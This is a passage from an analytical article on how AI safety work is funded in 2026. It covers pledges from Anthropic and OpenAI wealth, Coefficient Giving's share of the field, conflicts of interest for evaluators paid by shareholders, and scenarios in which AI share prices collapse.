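Companies often give services instead of cash, as Nvidia did with its computing time and Mercor with its experts' hours. Mercor's fund excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, a rule that would exclude its competitors. Donated services can be very useful to a laboratory that would have bought them anyway, but it can't use them to pay rent, and they may make it harder to switch to another supplier.

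### Pledged, donated and spent

Headlines about these fortunes often add together money at very different stages, which the table separates. The figures cover all causes, not just AI safety. They date from late September to late November 2026, except the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which is based on the March valuation.

| Source | Promised | Already given up by the donor | Paid to working charities |
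|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion, revocable | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | About $70 billion (estimate) | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Possible additions if the company's value rises | None clearly; Anthropic owns the fund and its $74 billion in shares | No timetable |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | – | The whole stake; value not published | Not published |
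| OpenAI Foundation | $815 million in grant commitments | About $220 billion, which the foundation owns | Nearly $200 million |

Anthropic has transferred shares to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns, so the shares haven't yet reached an independent charity. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern the fund.

An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund can't take them back, which makes this a much firmer commitment than the founders' pledge. But the law sets no deadline for passing the money on, so the donor could get a tax deduction in 2027 and not recommend a grant until 2040.

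### How much new donors could change

Many people working on AI safety hope that these donors will end the field's dependence on one foundation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a similar projection of at least $37 billion. If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than its main funders together expect to give in 2026.

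AI safety organisations will compete with many other charities for the money. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes how charities for wild animals and other unusual causes are preparing for the same windfall because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

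A more cautious estimate starts with the $70 billion from Anthropic's staff and their match. If they gave away 5% of it each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $350 million a year. Adding this to the total expected for 2026 would lower Coefficient's share from 54% to 45%. Coefficient would still be by far the largest funder, but a grantee it dropped would have many more people to ask for money.

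About 2,650 employees take part in the programme, so the $70 billion averages $26 million each, though this average is misleading because early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Someone with $26 million to give could single-handedly support a small research group by spending 5% of it each year. The field also has too few second opinions on proposals. Some of these donors could judge technical proposals themselves, and might fund an idea that a professional grantmaker had rejected.

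### Whether new donors will choose for themselves

Most of these people have full-time jobs and little experience giving away millions of dollars, so many will want advice. Coefficient is well placed to provide it. In 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that, besides Good Ventures, it was advising "dozens of other AI safety funders", some of whom could give billions. At the end of October Coefficient appointed Joe Huston to oversee the expansion of its advice to major philanthropists.

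The same $350 million could therefore make the field more or less concentrated, depending on who chooses the grants.

| Share of the new money that follows Coefficient's advice | Share of all AI safety money that Coefficient directs |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Half | 53% |
| All | 61% |

If half the money followed Coefficient's advice, the field would have more donors and a bigger budget, but Coefficient would direct almost the same share as it does now. If Moskovitz lost money or changed his mind, grantees would be safer than they are today because other donors would also be funding them. Applicants whom Coefficient's staff had rejected would benefit much less from the new money.

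Donors who avoid Coefficient may still rely on people already involved in other AI safety grantmaking. Longview also advises large donors. Lightcone Commons lets donors choose among 15 evaluators, but these include Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who have also evaluated grants for SFF, and Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund. Hazell counted at most 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide, so some overlap is unavoidable. The evaluators disagree with one another, and Lightcone's rules let a donor follow one even when the others disagree.

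Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". The best evidence on whether he is right will be where Anthropic's staff donate once they can give freely, and whether they fund groups Coefficient had turned down. Donor-advised funds will make these donations hard to trace.

### When donors own what grantees examine

Some AI safety groups test Anthropic's models or rate its safety practices. If people who own Anthropic shares pay for this work, a damaging report could make the donors poorer, as could laws that would slow the company down.

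Donations from AI companies and their staff could make the field as a whole less critical of those companies, even if no donor threatens a grantee or asks it to change its conclusions. Anthropic's employees presumably joined because they thought its approach was reasonable, and they may sincerely prefer to fund groups that agree. Evaluators who work with the companies might then grow quickly, while groups that want to stop the companies from building stronger models stay small.

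Donors might also be keener to fund scrutiny of a competitor. A grant from an Anthropic shareholder to investigate OpenAI may support excellent research, but OpenAI could reasonably ask why the donor chose that subject. The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite incentive, because most of its wealth depends on the company whose models its grantees might test, and one of OpenAI's co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme.

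Charities that hold Anthropic shares have a financial interest in the company but often little say over it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities irrevocably gave their votes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company's donation match uses a class of shares that normally has no votes (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A charity can sell these shares, but it can't use them to press for more caution while it holds them.

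Critics most often point to two personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Tallinn led the 2021 investment and is an observer on Anthropic's board. These details come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which isn't very reliable. For example, it puts Coefficient's giving across all causes at about $336 million, while Pollard puts it at more than $8 billion. Tallinn's observer role in particular needs confirmation from him or Anthropic.

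Even if every detail is right, the connections don't show that either man changed a grant to help Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked for signs that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's decisions and found none. It also says that nothing exists to prevent such influence, but an outsider would have trouble knowing that, because a funder may have internal rules it doesn't publish. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because there would be no record if a grantmaker quietly decided not to pursue an awkward project.

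The best test case so far is SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk. According to the newsletter, Tallinn is its main funder and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings, but SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, most recently to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so it clearly feels able to criticise the company. The ranking could still be biased, since SaferAI could give every company a low score and still treat Anthropic more leniently than the others. A second rating by people with no connection to any of the companies would help to show whether it does.

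Evaluators need access to models as well as money. METR has largely avoided the field's dominant funder, but it can test unreleased models only if the companies let it. An evaluator with fully independent donors could still worry that companies would withdraw this access after a harsh report.

### What the funders' rules leave uncovered

Since October 2026, Coefficient's policy has been to give any shares it receives in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) warns its other donors that the shares won't produce cash for some time.

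The policy stops Coefficient from profiting if it invests in a company that sells AI testing tools and later supports a law requiring such tests. But the policy covers only future shares from Coefficient's own investments, and it allows exceptions. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake had already gone to the unnamed non-profit. That transfer stopped them from profiting personally, but outsiders can't tell whether the non-profit has sold the shares or whether it funds AI safety.

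The policy also doesn't apply to the other donors Coefficient advises. An Anthropic employee could keep millions of dollars in shares and, on Coefficient's advice, pay for an evaluation of Anthropic. Coefficient could also benefit indirectly from the companies' success. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, so if the donated shares do well, it could give the charity less of its other money and spend the difference elsewhere. Nothing suggests that Coefficient plans to do this.

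The Astralis Foundation is stricter and takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees can therefore criticise Anthropic without worrying that an Anthropic engineer is paying for their work through Astralis. The rule excludes some of the field's richest potential donors, but Astralis still planned to raise about $100 million in 2026.

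Manifund's description of the rule doesn't include people who only invest in AI companies, though an early investor might own far more of a company than most of its employees do. Astralis also held a joint call in October with Macroscopic, an early investor in Anthropic, so one project could have received money from both. Astralis's grantees can still take money from AI companies.

Donors could reduce the conflict of interest by selling their shares before funding anyone who evaluates the company. A donor-advised fund can sell the shares as soon as it receives them. But an employee who has given away a tenth of their shares still owns the rest, and would lose money if an evaluation hurt the company.

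### If AI share prices fell by 80%

Neither rule protects the field if AI companies' share prices crash. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of these companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with their share prices.

The loss depends on how much of the money comes from AI shares. If donors cut their giving in line with the value of those shares, an 80% fall would remove 80% of the part of the field's income that comes from them. The table applies this to the $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

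| Share of giving that depends on AI share prices | Income lost | Income left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | $1.48 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $1.11 billion |
| 75% | 60% | $0.74 billion |

The funders with known or suspected exposure account for about three quarters of the total, but the last row is probably too pessimistic because Moskovitz and Tallinn have other wealth, and a rich donor can keep giving through a bad year. A middle estimate of 50% seems reasonable, though nobody without access to these donors' finances can check it.

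New donors from AI companies would make the fall steeper. Suppose half of the $1.85 billion is exposed, and Anthropic's staff add another $1 billion a year, all of it from their shares. The field would then have $2.85 billion, about two thirds of it exposed. If the exposed money fell by 80%, the total would drop by 54% to $1.31 billion. That is still more than the $1.11 billion the field would have after the same fall without the staff's donations. But its organisations would have to shrink by more than half, and they might already have hired people and signed leases on the assumption that the money would last.

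An organisation with several funders can still be at risk if their wealth depends on the same company. An institute that gets a quarter of its $5 million budget from each of four Anthropic employees is better protected against one funder losing interest than an institute that relies on a single foundation. But if Anthropic's shares fall by 80% and all four employees cut their gifts to match, it is left with $1 million.

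This can happen without a fall in prices across the whole industry. On 23 November Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose by about 6%. MarketWatch also warns that the end of the lock-ups could push the price down. By early February, more than twice as many shares could be free to trade as at the listing. Employees who have to wait until spring to give will bear that risk until then.

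A company whose share price had collapsed might also cut its own safety team, so outside groups could lose income just as they had more work to do. Some could live on savings for a while. Redwood Research recorded only $22,060 in income in 2024, after $10 million the year before, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. That drop may only reflect a large grant recorded in the previous year's accounts. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at the same rate. A new group living on one six-month grant would have to find another donor or close.
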